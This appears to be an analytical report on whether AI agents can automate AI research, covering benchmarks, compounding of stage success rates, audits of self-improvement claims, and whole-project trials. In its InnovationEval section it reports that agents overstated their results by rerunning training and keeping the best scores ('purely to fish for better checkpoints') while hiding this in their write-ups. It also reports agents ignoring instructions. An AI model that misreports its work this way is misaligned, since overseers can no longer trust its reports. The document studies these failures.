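ASI-Bench provides direct evidence of how much supplied information helps agents, because Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with different amounts of guidance. The benchmark has 60 research tasks in 11 fields, from mathematics to medicine. In one task, the agent must predict how a physical system changes over time. With full guidance, it receives the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. At the next level, it is told only the type of equation and some suitable methods. At the third, it receives only the data, the goal and the required outputs. The data and scoring are the same at every level.

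Across 18 harness-model combinations, the average score fell from 50.9 out of 100 with full guidance to 29.1 with only the method specified. It fell only slightly further, to 26.6, when the agents had to choose the method themselves. Adding irrelevant information had almost no effect.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents' main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure. The numbers fit this explanation, but others are possible. The models may already have been able to guess the method, in which case naming it would have helped them little. Full guidance may also reveal which of several reasonable choices scores best. Without it, an agent that made a different but defensible choice would lose points. Zhou and colleagues put every task through several rounds of expert review, which should have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

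The result is still a reason for caution about benchmarks that supply a method, as PaperBench does. It also shows that a high score on one research benchmark implies little about performance on another. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one with a 97% success rate on RE-Bench, averaged 31.7 on ASI-Bench when it had to choose the method. The two benchmarks use different scales, and most ASI-Bench tasks are outside AI, but a reader who knew only the RE-Bench figure would probably have expected a higher score.

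A harness can also take over part of the research. An agent working on an MLE-bench competition usually has to judge its own attempts and choose which one to submit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing submissions by their true test scores raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, so agents were missing medals by choosing poorly. Bugs in an agent's code can also make a weak solution look strong.

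AIRA2 handles evaluation for its agents. It sets aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% for the final choice, hides the answers from the agents, and evaluates every solution in a separate container. On a subset of 30 competitions, it reached an average percentile rank of 83.1 after 72 hours, which corresponds to about 170th place in a competition with 1,000 entries. This result measures the whole system, including the evaluation method that people designed, so it is weaker evidence that the underlying model can design a sound evaluation, which is part of a researcher's job.

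Most benchmarks also provide a tidy starting point. ARE-bench instead takes requests from researchers' real sessions with AI agents and provides the files as they were when each request was made, including outdated versions and failed attempts. Each of its 75 tasks is a single request, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. The agent also receives a summary of earlier decisions that still apply.

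In one task, two agents each got a broken training program running again. One passed all 20 checklist items, but the other passed 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the reference paper required. A verifier that checked only whether training resumed would have accepted both.

Lin and colleagues measured how often such errors matter by grading the same work in two ways. Three models each completed about 69% of the tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice. When it also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, their success rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. The narrow checklist therefore missed these failures and most of the difference between the models. The best of the seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, satisfied the full checklist on 66.2% of tasks.

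### From parts to a whole

An evaluator who knows how well an agent does each part of a job may want to estimate how often it could do the whole job. Suppose a project has six stages and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes all six with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of six stages would fail almost half of its projects if failures at different stages were independent. Without that assumption, it could complete anywhere from 40% to 90% of them. It completes 90% if the same 10% of projects fail at every stage. If each failed project fails at only one stage, the failures add up to 60% and the agent completes 40%.

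If an agent succeeds at each of a project's six stages 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes 53% of projects. Shared causes of failure usually raise this rate. For example, an agent may not understand one field and make mistakes throughout any project in it. Suppose half of the projects are in familiar fields, where the agent never fails, and the rest are in unfamiliar ones, where it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time. Its average at each stage is still 90%, but it completes (1 + 0.8⁶)/2, or 63%, of the projects.

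SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, has 65 test problems divided into 288 smaller ones, or about 4.4 each. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the smaller problems and 4.6% of the complete ones. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved only about 0.3% of problems with 4.4 parts. The actual rate was higher partly because problems with fewer parts are easier to complete, and probably also because the model's successes clustered in certain problems. The model is old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Even so, they show that multiplying success rates on the parts can give an estimate for the whole that is wrong by a large factor, and that a model can still solve a much larger share of the parts than of the complete problems.

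Error correction also raises the chance of finishing. Suppose the agent notices half of its failures and retries each of those stages once, again with a 90% chance of success. Its success rate per stage rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 94.5%, and it completes 71% of projects. If it noticed every failure, it would complete 94%. The benefit therefore depends on how easy errors are to notice. A crash is easy to notice, but a wrong interpretation of a result may look exactly like a right one, and every later stage will then build on it. ScienceAgentBench shows that many errors do not stop a program. In one configuration described by Zhang and colleagues, 92.2% of the agent's programs ran, but only 32.4% completed the task correctly.

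Backtracking, which Owen's interviewees described as a normal part of research, gives an agent a chance to correct earlier mistakes but also adds steps that can go wrong. If a project needs three passes through all six stages and nothing gets corrected, the chance of completing all 18 steps at 90% each is 15%. A real project falls somewhere between these cases, and component scores do not show where.

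Component scores may also be a poor measure of how an agent would perform in a project. A component test measures how well an agent does one stage with good inputs supplied by people, but in a project the agent has to build on its own earlier work. ARE-bench suggests that inherited files and decisions make a large difference, even when the request is clear.

Success at one stage of research also does not necessarily predict success at another. In MLRC-Bench, where agents try to improve on solutions to research competitions, ratings of their methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods worked. The ratings may have been accurate, since a novel method can fail, but a test of the agents' ideas alone would not have predicted their experimental results. On ARE-bench, Kimi K3 ranked third of seven models at coding and last at writing, while Qwen3.8-Max ranked fourth overall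 but second at writing.

### The case for component tests

Component tests remain useful despite these problems because they require fewer resources than complete projects, so evaluators can repeat them and estimate how much the results vary. Even AIRS-Bench, whose tasks take only a day each, can require a total of 480 GPU hours to attempt every task once, and tests of longer projects are much harder to repeat.

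When a model fails a whole project, an evaluator may not know what went wrong, but component tests can locate the weakness. Design and execution were among the three hardest stages of ARE-bench for every model, which gives developers a more specific problem to work on than an overall score would. SciCode used the same approach by adding scientific background to the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved 12.3% of complete problems, up from 4.6%, so missing knowledge had caused some of the failures.

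A low score on a skill that every project requires can limit how many projects an agent completes. If every project requires a certain kind of debugging and an agent can do it only 30% of the time, the agent cannot complete more than 30% of projects unless it gets further attempts, finds a way around the problem or has help. A high score on the same skill does not show that the agent can complete projects, because it may still fail at other parts of the work.

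This reasoning holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of the component. For its benchmark, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) selects everyday situations in AI research that researchers find straightforward and agents find hard. Such tasks are good for finding weaknesses, but scores on them will underestimate how well an agent handles an average day's work.

Component tests can also support claims about partial automation. Owen showed the researchers two proposed tasks. In one, the agent had to replace a component of a language model, retrain the model and report the results. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code for graphics processors. Five of the eight thought that AI that could do work like the first would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought so of the second. Some described their jobs in ways that suggested such agents could take over half of their current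 working hours. If agents did that half instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go twice as fast. The real effect could be larger or smaller, partly because experiments also need computing power.

The sceptics objected that the tasks were too simple or that unreliable agents would need too much checking. One researcher also argued that writing the code is part of understanding a new problem, because it makes a person notice each decision and helps with later debugging. If so, automating the coding could make the analysis worse, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

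A score on one component is misleading when readers take it for a score on the whole. Lin and colleagues note that Qwen reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench's code-only variant, which does not test the replication itself.

### Better products and better research processes

Some claims about AI research, such as those made in studies of recursive self-improvement, concern a process as well as its products. In a typical study, a program proposes changes to an AI system, tests them and keeps those that score higher. Researchers hope the improved system will also become better at making further improvements.

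Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined the evidence behind such claims. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase or a close variant, and found 90 experimental studies that described their own systems this way. Of these, 60% reported a test on tasks that had not been used to choose which changes to keep.

Separate tasks are necessary because repeated selection can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. Suppose a program tests 99 changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points. If the program keeps every change that beats the current best score, it will accept about four of them on average and report a gain of about five points. On new tasks, the expected gain is zero. This calculation assumes that the random errors are independent and normally distributed, so it does not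 predict the size of the apparent gain in any real study.

New tasks do not solve the problem if the final grader has the same bias as the grader that chose the changes. If the model guiding the search scores long answers higher, a similar model may do the same in the final test. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while the model's accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same.

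A single success also does not show that the process works reliably. Only 22% of the studies ran the complete process at least twice more and tested the results of those reruns. Outsiders often lack what they need to do this themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

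A real, repeatable gain does not show that the procedure for making improvements has itself improved, because the procedure and the system it works on both change as the system gets better. Suppose that any procedure gains 10 points when it starts from system A and 80 points when it starts from system B. A study that observes an early procedure on A and a later one on B will find a difference of 70 points, although the two procedures are equally good. Choosing systems with the same score does not prevent this, because one may be much easier to improve than the other. A better procedure can also make smaller gains because its system is already close to the maximum score.

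The solution is a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later procedures identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then compare the systems they produce. The test would also work for human research methods. A laboratory's models may improve each year because it buys more computing power, even if its research methods stay the same. To find out whether its methods had improved, the laboratory would have to give the old and new methods the same model to improve and the same resources.

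Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of these reported a related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on a matched budget. Many of the others compared a system that could change its procedure with one that could not. This can show that allowing changes is useful over a whole run, but it does not isolate the quality of the later procedure, because the two systems soon diverge.

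These counts record which tests the studies reported, and a system that was not tested might still have passed. A language model did the first round of classification, and people reviewed only some of the results. In a random sample that people coded independently, the share of studies with tests on unused tasks was 45% rather than 60%, and the share with repeated runs was 14% rather than 22%, so the original figures may be too high. A study that claims only to have produced a better system does not need a swap test, and a fixed procedure can still produce useful systems.

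## Trials of whole projects and evidence from real work

An agent's success rates on separate stages of research aren't enough to work out how often it could finish a whole project, because that also depends on whether its failures tend to fall in the same projects. Researchers can find out more directly by giving an agent a whole project and judging the result. These trials are expensive, so there are few of them. Companies' records of how they use agents cover far more work than these trials, but they are harder to check.

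### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a "shadow evaluation", in which agents worked on the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so they could not find the answers online or recall them from training. Researchers who wrote the submissions also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches. They helped set the budgets and graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

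One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the earlier data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, GPU credits, its own Linux computer and full web access. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. They could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

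The authors rejected both agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"). Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

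The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems in their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to correct a harness bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

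### Where the projects went wrong

Judging from the run logs, the agents seem to have had the most trouble deciding what to do after a disappointing result. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, on the basis of small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

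The agents' own reviewing tool did not accept any draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it often identified faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish this from two bad papers. A tool that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, so the agents' tool would also need testing on good papers.

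Both agents managed their resources badly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewing tool had rejected the paper again. Both ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

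Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and could not use the nearly 100 hours that remained. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But like them, it ran experiments too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. OpenClaw had been a plausible cause because the bug had forced it to restart the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of their working context each time.

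### How much two rejections can establish

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeds on half of such projects would fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the number of failures, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that similar problems appeared in every run, including two earlier trial runs.

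The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Either fact could have made them grade more strictly. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed changes written by humans, which gave a baseline for their strictness. These reviewers had no comparable human papers to grade, so nobody knows what score a capable researcher would have received for six days of work.

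Anonymous peer review would hide the author, but its decisions can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore regard shadow evaluations as a complement to blind review and benchmarks.

The TabPFN agent may have written up a negative result partly because the design required agents to submit a paper and did not let them report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But it had time to start again, and a researcher with most of a week left would probably have done so.

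Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent. The team chose the questions and interpreted the logs, so this view could have influenced the findings. Some co-authors read the logs differently and attribute the failures to faulty reasoning rather than a lack of creativity. The team released the expert reviews and the logs of the project whose original paper is now public, so others can check at least part of its interpretation.

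The study also didn't test the strongest model available, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what it can do in advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 instead. They also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures, agents could speed it up considerably without being able to write a good paper.

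### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also starts from a research paper, but it scores agents by a numerical result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation's first task, in which agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training that improves a language model's skills, and outperform a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and had no internet access.

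The comparison can be written as

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score)/(SDPO's score − baseline score).

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, that would mean a score of 63.5. But the technique made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, its share of the gain fell to 15%. The technique also seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

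Both agents nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the highest scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own repeats at all. An evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have credited both agents with a new technique that worked.

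Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' final papers. They used different models, but the task may also help explain the different result. An agent can raise a numerical score by repeating a run, but this helps less when experts judge the whole argument.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched SDPO's published result, so coming up with the idea was not the agents' only difficulty. This is compatible with the good engineering that Kirgis and colleagues observed, because getting an experiment to run is easier than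 getting a new training method to work as well as it did for its inventors.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is an idea that worked. Researchers try many ideas that fail and never appear in a paper, and nobody has measured how often a competent person with the same 3,000 hours would match SDPO. These agents fell well short of a successful human project, but the task doesn't show how they compare with a typical one. If Epoch used the restricted version of Fable 5, Anthropic's restrictions may also have affected its result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

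### ResearchGym

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had earlier built *ResearchGym* to make this kind of comparison cheaper and to cover more than one paper. From 1,387 papers at leading 2025 conferences, they selected five, on topics such as reinforcement learning and time-series analysis. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the older methods and the scoring script. The agent had to find a better method than the older ones with a single graphics processor, 12 to 24 hours, and a budget of $10 to $20 for model use.

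Garikaparthi and colleagues put the original method back into each task and roughly reproduced its published scores, so they knew an agent could solve the tasks. This is the same check as running a reference solution.

An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to different data or settings. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agent was impatient, managed its time badly and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues later found similar problems. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

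ResearchGym also divides the agent's score by the score of the original paper's method, and this ratio can be misleading. Suppose an older method scores 80 and the paper's method scores 84. An agent that submits the older method unchanged gets 80/84, or about 0.95, which looks close to human performance. It would get 0 under Epoch's formula. The number of runs that beat the older methods is therefore a clearer result than the ratio.

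A success rate of one in 15 can still be useful if successes are easy to recognise. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would include at least one success about half the time, and a researcher could discard the rest. But the single success in ResearchGym was on one of five tasks, and three runs per task are too few to show whether the agent could ever solve the other four. Repeated attempts also help only if the score is reliable. In InnovationEval, researchers had to check every claimed success by hand, which uses up the time the agents were supposed to save.

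These results are also getting old, since GPT-5 came out in 2025. The budget was less than 1% of what Kirgis and colleagues allowed. ResearchGym is therefore stronger evidence that agents can fail often and still occasionally succeed than it is of how often current agents succeed.

### Complete assignments in a simulated company

Software engineers also have to work out what to build, but most coding benchmarks leave this out by supplying a finished problem description. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) introduces a benchmark that places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Its 101 assignments each involve a different real software project. The agent starts with a short briefing and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions, and write the code, which hidden tests then check. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen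 im Team*, reports that the briefing averages about 200 words and that the important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average.

The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. According to Cornelißen, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven and GPT-6 Astra eight.

A gap this large can arise from the strict rule alone. Suppose an agent meets each requirement with a probability of 0.63, and its failures are independent. It then completes an assignment with *n* requirements with probability

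0.63ⁿ,

which is 40% for two requirements, 10% for five and 6% for six. This is the same compounding as in a six-stage research project. A completion rate of 8% therefore doesn't mean that the agents' work was nearly worthless, and a test rate of 63% doesn't mean that they could finish most assignments.

Agents' unfinished code is often close to passing its tests. *SWE-Residual* (2026) examines whether agents can take over code that another agent left incomplete. Of its 165 unfinished attempts at DeepSWE tasks, 88 failed only one to three tests. A developer might finish some of these in minutes, but a single failing test can also mean that a lot of work is missing.

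Another problem with pooling all tests into one pass rate is that tasks with more tests count for more. In *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several projects, an Opus model in Claude Code passed 74% of the tests for bug fixes and 40% of those for new features. Its overall rate was 47% because almost four-fifths of the tests were for features. Weighting the two types of change equally would have given 57% for the same results.

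Xuan's second experiment shows that the strict rule is only part of the explanation. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its test rate rose by about 16 percentage points, to roughly 79%. If failures were independent, and each assignment had enough requirements to produce the original 8% completion rate, that rate should have risen to about 27%, but it did not change. The remaining failures must have been spread across nearly every assignment.

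Some of these failures probably reflect poor tracking of the work. Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up when someone postponed an answer. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. Faulty tests may also have caused some failures, since one test that checks for an unstated detail can fail an entire assignment. If the tests for each of six requirements wrongly rejected correct work 5% of the time, even a perfect agent would pass only 74% of the assignments. Auditing the tests is therefore more important under a strict completion rule.

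Work that passes every test may still be inadequate. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can do the work of staff engineers, who take responsibility for a problem instead of receiving a precise specification. An attempt fails if it misses any essential criterion, and more than half of these criteria concern something other than whether the code works. For example, an agent can fail by not mentioning a risk or by overstating what it has done. The strongest agents succeed in about half of their attempts. Like the maintainers' verdicts in METR's study, this result depends on requirements that ordinary tests do not check.

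### OpenAI's own research tasks

All of these trials use tasks chosen for an evaluation. An AI company can also record how agents do on the work its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed such work without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
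| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months, so performance improved in everyday research as well as on benchmarks. But the rates are much lower than benchmark scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 had already succeeded in nearly all of its attempts at RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks, and METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Months after that model's release, the success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks was still below half.

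The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures cover whichever agents its staff were using, and the company estimated both the success rates and how long a person would have taken. Real tasks also lack the tidy starting point that most benchmarks provide. The trend is uncertain too, because researchers may give agents different work as the models improve. They might assign harder tasks, which would make the figures understate the improvement, or they might learn which tasks agents do well and stop assigning the rest.

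Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives average success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Several prominent benchmarks consist mainly of coding, yet some of the lowest rates here are for writing software. A benchmark's programming tasks may be easier because they come with a clear specification and tests.

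Researchers still do most of the work that benchmarks leave out. In an earlier report on its agents, OpenAI classified their activity using a framework from Epoch AI that is similar to Owen's six areas of research work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. In iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, though one researcher reported that an agent had suggested important ones.

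### From more activity to faster progress

Even a large rise in the work agents do may have a much smaller effect on what a company produces. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Progress in AI capabilities sped up far less over roughly the same period. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. Epoch's own estimate, which begins in late 2024, is 14 points a year. Some of this difference of about 17% may come from the different periods and versions of the index.

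A survey of OpenAI's research staff gives another rough measure. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's members to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, the agents make each person 10/6, or 1.67, times as productive. The median answer to a separate question about computing power was 30%, which by the same reasoning implies a factor of 10/7, or 1.43. Both calculations assume that output rises in proportion to staff or computing power, which is doubtful, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, researchers who use these agents every day seem to value them at less than a doubling of output.

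The same pattern appears in software development more broadly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases.

One explanation is that the work depends on other things that AI has not sped up. If coding takes a share *c* of the time behind a release and becomes *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

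1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*k*)

times as fast. An increase of 180% corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. With *c* at 0.36, the formula gives 1.3, the same as the rise in releases. So the gap would need no further explanation if coding were about a third of the work. However, the 180% is the top of a range and measures activity, not speed, so the match shows only that a bottleneck of ordinary size could produce a gap this big.

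In AI research, the bottlenecks could be decisions about what to study, which agents rarely make, or the supply of computing power for experiments. Growth in computing power also makes it hard to attribute gains to agents. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's supply of computing power had also grown substantially.

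Slow adoption may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that its agents had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June. Much of the research behind a model released in the autumn may therefore predate heavy use of agents. Use is also uneven. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. If the heaviest users have found better ways of working that others can copy, the effect on research could grow even without better models.

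A less favourable explanation is that some of the additional activity has little value. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct. Eight hours of an agent's work may also replace much less than eight hours of a person's, so agent-days measure an input to research rather than its results.

Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the agents it is assessing. It publishes some unflattering results, such as the 25% success rate on one kind of software, and acknowledges that its picture is partial. But outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted or how it judged success. Anthropic's evidence has a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions as a sign of AI improving itself, but a language model judged those sessions.

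### What would be better evidence

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It adds that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a set of measures to fill this gap. It argues that no single measure is reliable enough alone, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

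Some of their measures would help to distinguish between the explanations above. A record of how researchers divide their time could show whether agents free them to develop ideas or leave them checking agents' code. If time spent on review rose as fast as time spent on coding fell, the agents would mostly be shifting the bottleneck from coding to review. If a company published how it distributes its computing power alongside its output, it would be easier to tell whether more experiments came from agents or from more hardware. Headcount and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff would show whether companies are replacing researchers' labour.

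These measures describe what happened in a company but cannot show what would have happened without agents. To find that out, Chan and colleagues propose randomised trials that compare people and AI. In one version, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents and give both the same computing power. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which team produced them. This would avoid the main weakness of OpenAI's figures, which is that models improved, computing power increased and the choice of tasks changed at the same time.

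Such a trial would be hard to run. Researchers who would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents are unlikely to volunteer for the group without them, and a company in a close race may not want to slow half its projects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that trials take much more effort than staff surveys or standard evaluations. Companies may also refuse to publish figures on spending and computing power because competitors could use them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, and that independent organisations estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.
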